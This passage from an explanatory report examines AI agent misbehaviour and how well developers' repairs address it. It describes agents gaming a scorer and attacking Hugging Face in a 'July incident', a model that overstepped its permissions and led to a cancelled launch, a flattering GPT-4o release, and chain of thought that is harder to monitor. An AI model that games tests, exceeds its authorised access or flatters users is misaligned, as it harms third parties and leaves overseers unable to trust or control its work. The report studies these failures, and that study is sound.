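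OpenAI hasn't said which reward, if any, caused this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning it finished its tasks more often. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewarded finished work and gave too little weight to permission could have led to this behavior, which would also resemble the July incident, in which agents wouldn't give up. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

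OpenAI cancelled its next model because of a fault in the model's behaviour, which it found before the public could use the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI regards the decision as separate from the gap in its internet restrictions. This was a better result than with GPT-4o, when the company overrode its testers' doubts because the numbers looked good. However, OpenAI has not finished fixing the fault, and it hopes to build future models on the same base.

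### How well the repairs have worked

In some respects the development loop worked as its defenders expect. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, stopped recommending two faulty benchmarks and cancelled a release at some commercial cost. None of these failures did irreversible harm.

The July incident is weaker evidence for the loop than this suggests, because nobody stopped the main attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by 12 July. Many agents' runs had ended by then, and the attack had produced little that would help them fool the scorer. A week later, OpenAI discovered what had happened. The harm was limited partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Agents with more ambitious goals might have used the same access differently, and the next version of the loop would then have started from a much worse position.

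The record is less encouraging about whether repairs address the causes of cheating. OpenAI compares the July incident with a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Developers have since found and patched many particular exploits, and OpenAI says it has invested heavily in doing so. Those patches may all have worked, since the newer exploits required abilities that older systems lacked. But they evidently didn't remove the tendency to look for exploits, and in July that tendency harmed another company for the first time in OpenAI's published account.

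Companies now give agents longer tasks and watch them more closely, so more reports of cheating don't prove that cheating is getting worse. Comparisons between models on the same tests are more informative, but there are only a few. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in earlier public models. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions, although eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that its chain of thought was harder to monitor. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority. These comparisons measured different kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't form a single trend, but they give little reason to think that an improvement in one version will last into the next.
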